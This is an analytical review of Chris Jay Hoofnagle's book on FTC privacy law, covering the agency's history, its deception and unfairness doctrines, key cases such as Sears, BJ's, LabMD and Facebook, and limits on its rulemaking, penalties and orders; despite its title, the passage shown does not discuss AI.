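# Chris Jay Hoofnagle's "Federal Trade Commission Privacy Law and Policy" (2016) and its lessons for AI

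## The book, its history of the FTC, and its reviewers

*Federal Trade Commission Privacy Law and Policy* (2016) is a history and legal analysis of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. Its author, Chris Jay Hoofnagle, is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who teaches privacy law, consumer protection law and technology regulation. He is also of counsel to a law firm that advises venture capital and technology companies. His author page at Cambridge University Press lists him on boards for Constella Intelligence and Palantir Technologies.

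Congress created the FTC in 1914 and gave it five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party. By Hoofnagle's count, the agency was responsible for over seventy laws, on subjects as varied as "dolphin-free" tuna, fur labels and boxing matches. Its broadest power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The FTC came to regulate privacy under this general power because Congress has only ever regulated businesses' use of personal data sector by sector. As Hoofnagle explains in the chapter *Online privacy*, two companies can hold the same information about a person, but one may be subject to a specific privacy law and the other only to the FTC Act.

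The book has three parts. The first has five chapters on the agency's history, organisation and powers. The second has six, on online privacy, children's privacy, information security, unwanted marketing, financial privacy and international enforcement. Hoofnagle includes spam and telemarketing because he defines privacy to cover access to a person's attention as well as to their data. The third part is a single chapter of recommendations, and one of its headings, "The need to defend the FTC", fairly describes the book's purpose. Hoofnagle thinks that even lawyers who practise before the agency misunderstand it, and that organised business interests attack it to weaken consumer protection law. He wrote the history partly to answer them.

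He also started from an observation by two other law professors, Solove and Hartzog (2014). In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, they pointed out that more than fifteen years of FTC privacy enforcement had left no meaningful body of court decisions, because nearly every case ended in a settlement. In these settlements, called consent orders, the company accepts binding duties, usually without admitting wrongdoing. Other companies study the orders to learn what the agency expects, so the orders work much like precedents in the common law, which judges build up case by case. Hoofnagle agrees, and adds a hundred years of background and a survey of everything the FTC had done on privacy.

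Hoofnagle praises the FTC for building standards one case at a time, as the common law does, but warns it against the common law's old list of things a plaintiff had to prove in court, such as a specific harm to an identifiable person. Congress left those elements out of the FTC Act, and in his view the agency's modern critics want to put them back.

### The history as Hoofnagle tells it

*History of the Federal Trade Commission*, the book's opening chapter, traces the agency's origins to trusts, the business conglomerates that alarmed Americans around 1900. Hoofnagle suggests that most people felt the effects of industrialisation without understanding them. Congress responded with an agency unlike any before it, but he stresses that the FTC Act was a compromise between supporters who disagreed about its purpose. Some wanted the agency to help businesses comply with the law, and others wanted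 it to enforce the law against them. He finds that the same disagreement continues a century later.

The FTC's first reported case concerned a misleading product name, not a trust. The FTC (2014) recalled for its centenary that the Circle Cilk Company, a Philadelphia thread maker, was selling cotton thread as "Circle Cilk Embroidery Floss". The Commission reasoned that buyers would mistake "cilk" for silk, which would injure both them and honest silk dealers. It ordered the company to stop using the word for anything but silk. According to Hoofnagle, the advertising industry itself had asked for this sort of policing.

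The FTC's consumer protection work had a weak legal basis, however, because the original Act covered only methods of competition. In 1931 the Supreme Court's *Raladam* decision, over advertisements for diet pills, put that work in doubt. Other laws did little about dangerous products beyond requiring honest labels. Jeff Sovern, in *More on Hoofnagle's FTC Privacy Law and Policy*, reproduces one of the book's examples. Kopp's Baby Friend, a soothing agent for babies, secretly contained morphine and led to the deaths of nine infants. After a $25 fine, it returned to the market with the morphine listed on the label. Arthur Kallet and Frederick Schlink collected such cases in a 1933 bestseller, *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, which Hoofnagle credits with leading directly to stronger laws in 1938. These included the Wheeler–Lea Amendments, which added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to Section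 5, giving the FTC a formal duty to consumers.

Sovern remarks that the debate over disclosure versus other forms of regulation continues. In privacy, the debate is about notice and choice, the approach that treats people as protected if a company discloses its practices and they can decline. The morphine label illustrates well why Hoofnagle distrusts this approach.

The agency lost momentum again after 1938 and, in Hoofnagle's account, did not recover until the consumer movement of the 1960s. The FTC then proposed a cigarette label that linked smoking to cancer and death, but Congress blocked it and wrote its own labelling law. In 1969 an American Bar Association committee concluded that an unreformed FTC would serve no substantial purpose, and President Nixon's appointees began reviving it. The second chapter, *The FTC and the rise of consumerism*, describes how the FTC moved over the next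 decade from case-by-case enforcement to general rules, which could change the structure of a market.

The most notorious of these rules was KidVid, a proposal to regulate advertising to children. The agency had a long record in this area. In *Privacy of children*, Hoofnagle recalls that in the *Keppel* case it stopped a company from marketing candy to children with lottery-like inducements. But by the late 1970s the FTC's ambitions had angered much of the business community, and a stand-off with Congress followed. In 1980 Congress added procedural safeguards to the agency's general rulemaking power, and Szoka (2014) recounts that the agency then stopped using that power. The Reagan administration later cited the FTC as an example of government out of control.

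Hoofnagle thinks this episode is misremembered. He writes that KidVid was "the capstone of a Republican-initiated campaign", and he describes that campaign as bipartisan and incremental. He sees a parallel in information security, where Republican leaders brought the first cases and controversy came later, under Democrats. He also sees a recurring cycle in which critics deride the FTC for inactivity and Congress sometimes punishes it when it acts.

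The campaign's Republican origins undercut the idea that KidVid was one party's folly, but they don't show that the rule was wise. In *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission*, Beales and Muris (2024) also accept that Nixon's appointees launched the activism of the 1970s, yet they conclude that by 1980 the agency "had seriously overreached".

The history told by J. Howard Beales and Timothy Muris, both former senior FTC officials, differs most from Hoofnagle's on James Miller, the deregulation advocate whom Reagan made chairman. In the third chapter, *The modern FTC*, Hoofnagle grants that Miller strengthened the agency in some respects, but says he greatly slowed its work and used the post to promote an unflattering theory of regulators. He calls the period the FTC's doldrums. Beales and Muris say Miller laid the foundations for "40 years of acclaim" by turning the agency into a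 referee that enforced basic rules. Neither account is disinterested. Beales and Muris both held posts in Miller's FTC, and from 2001 to 2004 Muris chaired the agency while Beales ran its consumer protection bureau. Still, the three disagree much more about who deserves credit for the modern agency than about whether it was good. Hoofnagle calls the FTC "remarkably well led" in the two decades before his book, which include Muris and Beales's term, and all three count the National Do Not Call Registry among its successes.

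The FTC turned to privacy after Janet Steiger, whom the first President Bush appointed in 1989, had repaired the agency. It brought its first internet case in 1994, when many people still thought the internet was a fad, and began making statements on internet privacy in 1995. Its first privacy enforcement cases were about children. In 2006 it reorganised to give privacy a formal place, and it also began to hire technologists. There was still disagreement over which privacy policy it should pursue. Under Republican chairs it took a harms-based approach, choosing cases in which consumers suffered demonstrable injury, mainly financial or physical. Hoofnagle considers the creation of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 the FTC's main setback in this period. He reads it as a message from Congress that the FTC was not up to policing consumer finance.

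### The claim that the FTC always regulated technology

In the abstract to *Federal Trade Commission Privacy Law and Policy (Introduction and Excerpt)* (2016), Hoofnagle writes that the FTC's regulation of technology and privacy "is not new". He cites two cases as evidence. In the silk case, as he describes it, a company treated cotton so that it could pass for silk. The agency's first privacy case was against an early kind of information broker, which tricked people into revealing personal details so that debt collectors could find them. As advertising later moved from print to radio, television and the internet, the FTC adapted its investigations to each new medium.

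How strongly this supports Hoofnagle's claim depends on what counts as regulating technology. The FTC's own account of Circle Cilk attributes the deception to a misspelled word and doesn't mention how the cotton was treated. By that standard, a great many cases would count as technology cases. Better evidence for his claim is that the agency kept asking what an ordinary buyer would believe as each new medium appeared. It could apply that question to a thread label or a website's privacy settings without a new statute. Expertise in how the technology worked is a separate matter, and by Hoofnagle's chronology the FTC began hiring for it only in the decade or so before the book.

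### "Careful, bipartisan, strategic, and incrementalist"

Hoofnagle's central thesis is that the FTC is among the best available regulators of privacy because it has "matured into a careful, bipartisan, strategic, and incrementalist policy actor". He says that mediocre appointments plagued the agency until recently, so this description applies to the FTC of roughly 1990 to 2015. He credits much of the improvement to the people who ran it.

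Hoofnagle's evidence on the FTC's strategy is that its lawyers tend to look into dozens of companies before choosing the few cases that will set policy for the rest. In an interview with Solove about the book, he said that staff attorneys are the real day-to-day decision makers, that many stay for decades, and that commissioners mostly exercise power through a veto. He thinks this is part of why political change reaches the agency slowly. He says privacy enforcement changed focus under Republican leaders but did not stop.

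The thesis conflicts with public choice theory, which holds that officials act in their own interests. They seek bigger budgets or better jobs, or they come to serve the industries they regulate, which scholars call capture. Hoofnagle calls the FTC a "public choice anomaly". The theory predicts that an agency will grow rigid, but the FTC kept taking on new problems, from cigarettes to "green" marketing to data. A captured agency would have spared the largest companies, but the FTC seems to him to seek them out. Its jurisdiction is also so broad that no single industry can capture it. He observes that its leaders often work for far less than they could earn elsewhere and take on cases that close off later jobs in industry. He also jabs at public choice scholars, saying that their theory fits the agency better when they are running it.

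The argument about target selection is the most convincing of these, since anyone can check it against the list of respondents, which includes Google and Facebook. The argument about pay is weaker. Hoofnagle reports that law firm partners were competing for FTC jobs, but a public choice theorist would answer that a few years at the agency make a lawyer more valuable afterwards. Hoofnagle gets some support from Beales and Muris, who have no sympathy for his regulatory politics but also reject the idea that the revolving door had turned the career staff against reform.

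He also criticizes the agency. In the same interview he named data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information, as its biggest failure, and said it still relied too heavily on notice and choice. In the book he partly blames the FTC's own Bureau of Economics, which generally does not see privacy violations as having an economic value. He traces the wider resistance to the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. According to Hoofnagle's description printed in *Important Book From Chris Hoofnagle*, a post on a consumer law blog, Posner saw no harm in bait-and-switch advertising, although an FTC study of poor consumers in the 1960s had found it to be a major problem. Posner later retreated from these critiques, but the agency's guidelines on bait advertising had not changed since 1967.

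Hoofnagle is also not sure that cases will be enough. In the last chapter, *Strengthening the FTC and protecting privacy*, he points out that within a generation Americans moved their communications from the mail and the telephone, which the law shielded from snooping, to private systems whose owners may read them to target advertisements. In the introduction, he expects companies to use the same technology to set prices based on how desperate customers seem, or hold times based on how much customers are worth, through decisions that people "cannot comprehend or even perceive". He concedes that an enforcement agency may be unable to police such problems at all, and that continuous supervision might have to take its place.

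### Reception

The law professor Rebecca Tushnet wrote the most searching review, posted on her blog and based on an advance copy. She found the book detailed and clear, "learned a lot", and welcomed its point that an active regulator protects well-behaved businesses from the outliers in their fields.

Tushnet's main reservation is that she wanted "a bit more First Amendment analysis" that would fit Hoofnagle's policy proposals into free speech law. This gap matters in a book of recommendations, because a rule about who may send a message or pass on a fact can be challenged as a rule about speech. Hoofnagle himself warns that courts may strike down limits on marketing. For instance, a rule against spam may look hard to justify under the strict standards that the Supreme Court now applies, since people no longer pay for each email they receive. He offers partial answers, such as making credit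 bureaus' immunity from certain lawsuits conditional on their accepting privacy duties, and relying on industry codes, which avoid the constitutional problem and which the FTC can enforce as promises.

Tushnet also doubted Hoofnagle's analogy to seat belts. Carmakers once claimed that buyers did not care about safety, but seat belts proved very popular when they became an option. Hoofnagle wants the FTC's economists to help create a "seat belt" for internet commerce. She replied that by his own account consumers have great trouble understanding their privacy options, so it isn't clear how they would recognise one.

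Other reviewers raised fewer objections. In *Dee Pridgen's Review of Chris Hoofnagle's Federal Trade Commission*, Pridgen called the book "impressive, authoritative and useful", thought that its first part could stand alone as a reference work, and agreed that the FTC needs strengthening. The review by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) highly recommended the book, with the small warning that Hoofnagle mentions some things well before he explains them. In *Book review. Federal Trade Commission. Privacy Law and Policy*, published in the *European Data Protection Law Review*, Alessandro Mantelero judged it a valuable tool for Europeans who want to understand the American approach. Casey D. Duncan, in the *Law Library Journal*, called it an important book and an excellent example of an agency history.

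Several of the endorsements on the publisher's page come from people close to the book. Daniel Solove, who called it "the definitive book" on the FTC's work in privacy and security and praised it again on his own blog, co-wrote the article on which Hoofnagle builds and gave feedback for the book. He later wrote *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge, but Not Without Help From Congress* with Hoofnagle and Hartzog (Hoofnagle, Hartzog and Solove 2019), which also considers whether the agency is fit for the job. Paul Schwartz, who called the book a landmark, is a Berkeley colleague of Hoofnagle's and commented on the whole manuscript. Priscilla Regan, another endorser, led a workshop on the final chapter. The acknowledgments do not mention the other four endorsers, Norman Silber, William Wilkie, Astra Taylor and Bruce Schneier. Tushnet has a looser tie to the book through David Vladeck, a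 former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, which she disclosed in part. Vladeck was her colleague and had also read the manuscript, and Hoofnagle endorses his view that an affront to dignity can be reason enough to bring a case.

All the reviews found in a search are favourable. Supporters of the harms-based approach, whom Hoofnagle most wanted to answer, seem not to have reviewed the book. The praise is good evidence that specialists found the book thorough and useful, but much weaker evidence for its thesis, because most of these reviewers had little reason to disagree with it.

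## How deception and unfairness work, and how privacy cases extended them

Congress banned unfair and deceptive practices without defining either term. It expected any list of bad practices to go out of date quickly and leave loopholes, so it left the details to the FTC, subject to court review. The definitions the agency uses today come mostly from two letters it wrote to members of Congress in the early 1980s to explain how far its power reached.

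### Deception, and the duty to have evidence

In its letter on deception, the FTC (1983) set out three elements. First, a claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers, though the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. Second, those consumers must be acting reasonably. A bakery can sell "Danish pastry" made in the United States, for instance, because hardly anyone will think it came from Denmark. Third, the misleading point must be material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims about matters such as health, safety and cost.

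An interpretation can be reasonable even if most people don't share it. If a company aims its claims at children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand them. It also judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so a misleading headline may still be deceptive even if the fine print is accurate. A seller who gets a customer's attention through deception may have broken the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying. These rules came from cases about products such as mouthwash and encyclopedias, but they suit privacy policies well.

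Even a true claim can break the law if the seller had no evidence for it. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, an article about the 1972 decision that established this rule, the FTC warned advertisers that they needed a "reasonable basis" for a claim whether or not the product worked. The reasoning is that buyers take a factual claim to mean that the seller has grounds for it, so a seller without grounds misleads them even if the claim is true.

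Lawyers call this duty substantiation. Under the FTC's policy statement on substantiation, a company that advertises "tests prove" must have the tests. For plainer claims, the evidence required depends on the product, the type of claim, the cost of getting evidence, the benefits if the claim is true, the consequences if it is false, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. Evidence gathered after the claim is made doesn't satisfy the duty, although the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to sue or how broad an order to seek. Hoofnagle credits the agency with applying this duty to the internet early on, by establishing that companies needed a justification before claiming that their services were more private or secure.

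### Unfairness

The letter on unfairness came first, in December 1980. Since 1964 the FTC had considered whether a practice injured consumers, violated public policy or was unethical. In the letter, all five commissioners agreed to treat injury as the main test. The injury had to be substantial, consumers had to be unable to reasonably avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition could not outweigh it. The commissioners also said the agency had never found a practice unfair on ethical grounds alone and would not do so in future.

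Substantial injury usually meant lost money, as when a company's servicemen took home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought something. A risk to health or safety could also count. The commissioners ruled out trivial and speculative harm, but a footnote added that a small harm to many people or a significant risk of concrete harm could be enough. They would weigh the injury against the benefits of the practice. For example, a seller who leaves out complex technical data makes it harder to choose, but may be able to charge less. The commissioners accepted that people could avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test everything they bought, but considered this too expensive to expect of them.

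Congress wrote this test into law in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The statute bars the FTC from declaring a practice unfair unless the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers" and meets the other two conditions. The commissioners had said that a sufficiently clear public policy could settle the question of injury on its own, but the statute allows public policy only as supporting evidence.

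### Sears, from investigation to order

In April 2007 Sears began inviting some of its customers to join an online "community". The pop-up invitation, which the FTC reproduced in its complaint, began "Ever wish you could talk directly to a retailer?" Members could earn $10, but they had to install software that Sears said would track their "online browsing". The software also monitored secure sessions with other companies' websites. According to the FTC, the information it collected included online bank statements, prescription records and library borrowing histories.

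Sears disclosed the tracking, but not where people would look. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Comments to FTC Regarding Sears Petition* (2017), written after Sears asked for changes to its settlement, the disclosure was ten screens into a 54-page privacy statement, at the end of a multi-step registration process. The first critics were outside the government. Benjamin Googins, a researcher at the software company Computer Associates, found very little mention of tracking during installation. Edelman, in *The Sears "Community" Installation of ComScore*, agreed and argued that the notice fell far short of standards the FTC had already established.

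The agency investigated, and its staff gave Sears a draft complaint before the commissioners had voted to issue it. Sears then signed an agreement admitting that the FTC had jurisdiction, but not that Sears had broken the law. The commissioners provisionally accepted the agreement and gave the public thirty days to comment (Federal Register, 2009). Alan Charles Raul, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, objected that the order was an attempt to set a new standard for disclosure. On August 31, the FTC (2009) replied to Raul and issued its complaint and a final order that kept the disputed requirement.

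Sears could have fought the case instead of settling. The FTC would then have held its own hearing and, if it found a violation, ordered the company to stop. Sears could have appealed to a federal court, but the court would have had to accept any FTC findings of fact that were supported by evidence. Companies also have reason to settle because, as Hoofnagle said in his interview with Solove, the agency often finds other deceptive practices once it starts investigating.

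The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2009) gave Sears three days to stop collecting data from software already installed and five days to destroy the data it had collected. If Sears offered tracking software again, it had to describe the data and its uses on a separate screen, before any licence or privacy policy, and get consent through a button that was not already selected. The order lasts until at least 2029.

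According to Hunton's *Sears Settles FTC Enforcement Action Regarding Consumer Tracking*, the FTC acknowledged that the tracking software worked substantially as the licence described. It objected that the phrase "online browsing" gave people a very different idea of the software from the one in the fine print. Hoofnagle considers this the agency's most important privacy case. As he reads it, the FTC applied its false advertising cases to a contract and concluded that people don't really consent to fine print that would surprise them.

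Because Sears settled, no court ruled on that conclusion. The remedy still relied on notice and choice, though it required much better versions of both, so the case undermines that approach less than Hoofnagle's description might suggest. But a good enough notice can make a practice unworkable. Few people would probably accept $10 after a first screen that mentions their bank statements. In the abstract of a later chapter, reprinted in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on FTC Regulation of Cybersecurity and Surveillance*, Hoofnagle argues that the FTC has raised the quality of consent so far that some kinds of surveillance are now practically impossible to carry out legally.

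### BJ's and DSW

Sears had at least said something the FTC could call misleading. The agency had already gone further in 2005, when it brought cases against the discount warehouse chain BJ's Wholesale Club and the shoe retailer DSW after hackers broke into their networks to steal payment card details. According to Mondaq's *BJ's and DSW Cases Open a New Front*, the new strategy targeted companies that had given consumers no assurances about protecting their information. The FTC's six earlier security cases since 2002 were all against companies that had made allegedly deceptive claims in their privacy statements, according to Arnold & Porter's *Reasonable Security* (2006).

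FTC Chairman Deborah Majoras told a Senate panel that the BJ's case was the first in which the agency had alleged that poor data security could be an unfair practice, as InternetNews' *Congress Reacts to Breach Onslaught* reported. The complaint closely followed the wording of 45(n), and the facts fitted it well. Thieves had made millions of dollars of fraudulent purchases, according to an FTC announcement quoted by TeachPrivacy, and shoppers have no way to see how a store keeps card numbers.

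In its case against BJ's, the FTC listed several lapses, including a failure to encrypt customers' information, and alleged that "taken together" they did not provide reasonable security. It did not have to argue that any one of them was illegal. This makes it easier for the FTC to act against a company that is careless in many small ways, but harder for other companies to know what they must do. Goldman (2005), in *FTC Settles Another Case for Failure to Use Reasonable Security*, could not tell how BJ's had differed from the rest of its industry. If BJ's had not differed, he wrote, the case had significant implications for everyone who handled credit cards. The FTC announced its settlement with DSW that December, and Mondaq (2005) reported that both companies had to get independent security audits every two years for twenty years.

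Hoofnagle doubts that consumers could have won any of these cases themselves. A suit over the thefts would probably have failed because courts generally don't hold a business liable for other people's crimes. Sears customers would have lost because courts expect people to read what they agree to. He also mentions judges' hostility to class actions and the rules on standing, which limit who can sue. These are predictions, but they support one of his main arguments, that the FTC is useful partly because it can bring cases that private plaintiffs can't.

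Hoofnagle does not want more cases like BJ's, though. By Tushnet's account, he thinks card issuers have managed to define fraud as a failure of merchants' security, which leaves shops with the "Sisyphean" task of keeping a widely shared number secret. He would rather the FTC pursued breaches that people can't detect or fix themselves, such as leaks of their internet searches.

### From deception to unfairness

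Hoofnagle finds that the FTC has historically approached new problems through deception first, then moved towards unfairness as companies' methods became too subtle to call deceptive. He thinks privacy has now reached that stage. A company whose contract allows it to do almost anything with personal data has promised very little, so the FTC has less basis for a deception case. Many problems also arise after people have read the notice and handed over their data, when they may find it hard to leave a service. He told Solove that the agency must be "bold enough" to treat more of these later changes as injuries.

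Subtlety is only part of the explanation. In a speech published by the FTC (2003), Beales, then head of the consumer protection bureau, said that after the fights of the 1970s the agency almost entirely avoided unfairness in the 1990s and treated it as "the theory of last resort". The FTC began policing the internet in those years, so its first privacy cases would probably have relied on deception no matter how crude the practices were. It needed unfairness against BJ's because there was no promise to enforce, not because failing to encrypt card numbers is especially subtle.

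Even vague industry pledges can be useful to the FTC. Companies often adopt a voluntary code to head off regulation. If a company tells the public that it follows the code and then breaks it, that statement is false and the FTC can bring a deception case. Hoofnagle uses this to explain why the agency seems credulous about new self-regulatory groups. Privacy advocates find the codes empty, but to the FTC, in a line that Tushnet quotes, "the industry has just rested its foot in a trap". A code can also help in an unfairness case, as evidence of what reasonable companies do, which would partly answer Goldman's complaint about BJ's. Joining a code doesn't guarantee that a company is safe from the FTC, which warned in its substantiation policy that it would not automatically defer to a self-regulatory group's approval.

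The deception theory makes a company's voluntary promise to follow an industry code binding, but this is a rather weak constraint. The industry writes the code and can leave out whatever would be expensive to obey, and a company that never signs up has made no promise to break.

### Does the FTC have to prove harm?

In his introduction, Hoofnagle complains that critics want the FTC to prove that a practice "harmed" consumers, although "this requirement does not exist anywhere in Title 15". This is misleading about unfairness, because section 45(n) of Title 15 requires the FTC to show in every unfairness case that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. His sentence is defensible if he means that the FTC need not prove harm that has already happened.

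Hoofnagle's argument is much stronger for deception. Fair (2019), in an outline of the law, writes that the FTC "need not prove actual injury to consumers" in such cases. The 1983 letter also defines injury more broadly than most people would expect. Consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently had they known the truth, so "injury and materiality are different names for the same concept". The commissioners added that they took consumers' preferences as given and didn't need to decide whether these were objectively justified. So if people care who sees their library records, a company that misleads them about it has injured them, even if they lost no money. This supports Hoofnagle's view that thwarted expectations can count as injury.

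The book doesn't settle whether an affront to dignity can make a practice unfair. Congress did not define "substantial injury", which leaves room for the idea. But in the 1980 letter the commissioners said that emotional and other subjective harm would not ordinarily be enough. They said it might be enough in extreme cases with clear tangible injury, and cited the law against harassing late-night calls by debt collectors.

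Defenders of the harms-based approach have a good reply, which Beales emphasized in his speech well before the book appeared. In the 1970s, he said, the FTC had used unfairness to "legislate against perceived violations of 'public policy'", which alarmed Congress. Requiring injury, and weighing it against benefits, restored some discipline. Without that requirement, a majority of commissioners could ban a practice because they found it distasteful. The weighing that Congress demands would also be difficult, because many intrusive practices help pay for free services, and nobody knows how much of that benefit an affront to dignity should outweigh. Beales still wanted the agency to use unfairness. He thought it had become too timid about doing so in the 1990s, and he welcomed the doctrine's return.

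In a heading in his final chapter, Hoofnagle calls the harms-based approach "a policy invention". He is right about the version that focuses mainly on financial or physical harm and applies the same standard to deception, because Congress never required that. Congress does require substantial injury in unfairness cases, under the statute itself.

This matters because Hoofnagle wants the FTC to rely more on unfairness, the one theory for which the statute demands injury. Most people never deal with data brokers, for example, so brokers have often made no statement to them that could be deceptive, and the FTC has to show that the brokers' business injures them. Hoofnagle says the agency struggles even internally to explain that injury. He suggests it look to its false advertising cases, where it once had similar trouble.

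## What limits the agency: rules, money, orders and politics

The FTC can usually get a company to stop an unfair or deceptive practice. It has much more trouble banning that practice across an industry, taking money from a first offender, or checking that a company under an FTC order has changed. Hoofnagle described all these problems in 2016, and court decisions have since made several worse. He also counted bipartisan leadership among the agency's strengths, but by June 2026 the FTC had no Democratic commissioners.

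### Rules

Hoofnagle prefers case-by-case enforcement partly out of necessity. According to Tushnet, Hoofnagle sees little chance of general privacy rules because the FTC's procedure for making them is unusually difficult. Most federal agencies publish a draft, take written comments and issue a final rule with their reasons. For rules about unfair or deceptive practices, the FTC must instead follow the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975, which Congress made stricter in 1980 after the fight over KidVid.

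Under this procedure, the FTC first announces that it is considering a rule and notifies the congressional committees that oversee it. Before it publishes a draft, it needs reason to believe that the practice is widespread. If the rule would have large economic effects, the FTC must also publish a preliminary analysis of the costs, benefits and alternatives. Interested parties can then ask for a hearing, and may be able to cross-examine witnesses about disputed facts. Companies can challenge the final rule in court, where the FTC needs substantial evidence for the facts it relied on. Each step takes time and gives opponents something to challenge.

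The "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as starting one, shows how this can go wrong. The FTC began work on it in 2019 and issued it in October 2024. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck it down because the FTC had skipped the preliminary analysis, having at first estimated that the economic effects would be too small to require one. The judges did not decide whether the rule was a good idea.

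### Money

In *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge* (2019), Hoofnagle, Hartzog and Solove explain that the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. This limit is partly reasonable, because Section 5 is so broad that a company may not know a new practice is illegal until the FTC objects. The FTC's order serves as a warning, and the company pays a civil penalty only if it then violates the order. But the limit also protects companies that knew they were breaking the law.

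The three authors suggest a way around it. If the FTC fully litigates a case and wins, it can send the decision to other companies that do the same thing and seek penalties from any that continue. In 2021 the agency sent such notices to more than 700 companies about fake reviews and endorsements. This approach is harder to use for privacy because the FTC has settled nearly all its privacy cases. A settlement gets quick results against one company, but the FTC can't use the resulting consent order to seek penalties from others in this way.

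The FTC can win large judgments when Congress has legislated on a subject, but most uses of personal data have no such law. The Supreme Court made the agency's powers sound more formidable in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a ruling on whether the President can dismiss commissioners at will. In a footnote, the majority listed recent judgments, including $2.5 billion against Amazon and $425 million against the credit bureau Equifax. The FTC won these under more specific laws, on online subscriptions and financial privacy.

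The FTC often can't collect all the money it wins. According to Hoofnagle, defendants paid in full in only about 25 percent of judgments and settlements in the decade before his book, though the share of the money collected could be higher or lower. Some companies resisted, some fraudsters had already spent the money, and others hid it. In one $16 million case, the FTC had to subpoena 64 entities and obtain 35 garnishments, which are orders to seize money that third parties owe or hold.

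Since then the agency has also lost one of its main ways to get refunds for consumers. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask a federal court for a permanent injunction, and for decades courts let it recover consumers' losses in the same lawsuit. The Supreme Court unanimously ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker's payday lending companies had misled borrowers about the cost of their loans, and a lower court had ordered repayment of about $1.3 billion. The justices held that an injunction governs future conduct and doesn't cover repayment for past conduct. Other sections of the Act allow refunds, but only under conditions that the FTC was avoiding by using Section 13(b).

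These conditions are hard to meet in a privacy case. Unless a company has broken a specific rule, the FTC must first win an order through its own administrative process. Then it must go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that sells location data under a vague privacy policy may be acting unfairly without being clearly dishonest or fraudulent.

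Hoofnagle had thought the FTC was lucky in its opponents because many were fraudsters who fight hopeless cases and, in a line Tushnet quotes, "create terrible precedents for other companies". But the case of Tucker, who went to prison over his lending business, set a terrible precedent for the FTC.

Hoofnagle and colleagues considered resources the FTC's greatest constraint. In 2019 it had a budget of just over $300 million and about 1,100 staff, of whom no more than 50 worked on privacy. Britain's data protection regulator had over 700 people for that subject alone. The FTC was announcing about 15 to 20 Section 5 settlements a year, so some small companies thought they were too unimportant for it to notice. They wanted Congress to pay for around 100 cases a year, after which the agency could study whether the cases had a deterrent effect. But for fiscal year 2026 the FTC requested about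 $384 million, roughly its 2019 budget adjusted for inflation, and again about 1,100 staff.

### Orders

Since the FTC can rarely fine a first offender, the terms of the order the company accepts matter a great deal. Google accepted an order in 2011 over Buzz, a social network it had added to Gmail. It agreed to twenty years of monitoring and promised a "comprehensive privacy program" "reasonably designed to address privacy risks" in its products.

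Hoofnagle doubted that the FTC could enforce such a promise. To have a company held in contempt, the agency must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the company disobeyed an express and unequivocal command. A judge can easily tell whether Sears destroyed its tracking data within five days, as its order required, but would find it much harder to tell whether a privacy program is reasonable. Hoofnagle wrote that Google could substantially comply and its program could "still be inadequate to protect privacy in a meaningful way".

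The FTC did fine Google $22.5 million under the Buzz order in 2012, for tracking users of Apple's Safari browser after telling them it would not. This doesn't resolve Hoofnagle's doubt, because the FTC had to show only that Google had made a false statement, not that its privacy program was inadequate. The agency had been policing false statements for a century.

The FTC relies on outside accountants and security consultants to check on such programs. In *Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments* (2016), Hoofnagle examined the reports on Google and on TRENDnet, another company under an FTC order. He warned that policymakers mistake these "assessments" for formal audits, which are more rigorous. In an assessment, the consultants evaluate what managers claim about their own company's protections. He also noted that producing the reports has become a lucrative business for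 accounting and security firms.

Two years later, a court found a more basic problem with vague orders. LabMD was a small medical laboratory whose billing manager had installed a file-sharing program that exposed a file on about 9,300 patients. Unlike almost every other company in its position, LabMD refused to settle. The FTC ordered it to adopt a "reasonably designed" security program, in language much like that of the Google order. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court assumed that the lax security was unfair but threw out the order because it didn't tell LabMD to stop doing anything in particular. A judge asked to enforce it would have had to decide what security was reasonable, and might have ended up managing the company's data security.

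Hoofnagle and the appeals court both found the FTC's orders too vague, although he worried that companies would do too little and the court that they could not know what they had to do. The FTC responded by writing more detailed orders. In early 2020 the head of its consumer protection bureau said that the new orders required specific safeguards, such as staff training and encryption, and made senior managers answer to the board for them. These duties are easier to enforce, but they will go out of date sooner, which is a drawback in an order that lasts twenty years.

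The largest test of an order came in July 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier settlement with the FTC. The settlement also required Facebook's board to oversee privacy and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance. Critics, including two dissenting commissioners, objected that Zuckerberg escaped personal liability and that the company's business model stayed the same.

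Hoofnagle and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that the FTC "just created a better paper trail for when Facebook surveils its users". But they point out that the penalty was by far the largest in any privacy settlement in the world, and no other regulator had come close to its impact. They think changing the business model would require Congress to limit the power of platforms.

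This division of responsibility seems fair, though it concedes a lot. The case shows that the FTC can impose an enormous penalty on a company that breaks an order, but reaching that point took years, and by then Facebook had the users it wanted. In the last chapter of his book, *Strengthening the FTC and protecting privacy*, Hoofnagle had written of "the urgency for quick action".

### The Bureau of Economics

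The FTC's economists also influence how much money it seeks. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Inner Privacy Struggle* (2018), Hoofnagle expands on the book's criticism of the Bureau of Economics. The bureau had about eighty economists with doctorates, twenty-two of whom worked on consumer protection, alongside more than 300 lawyers. The lawyers choose the cases, and the economists evaluate them and recommend remedies.

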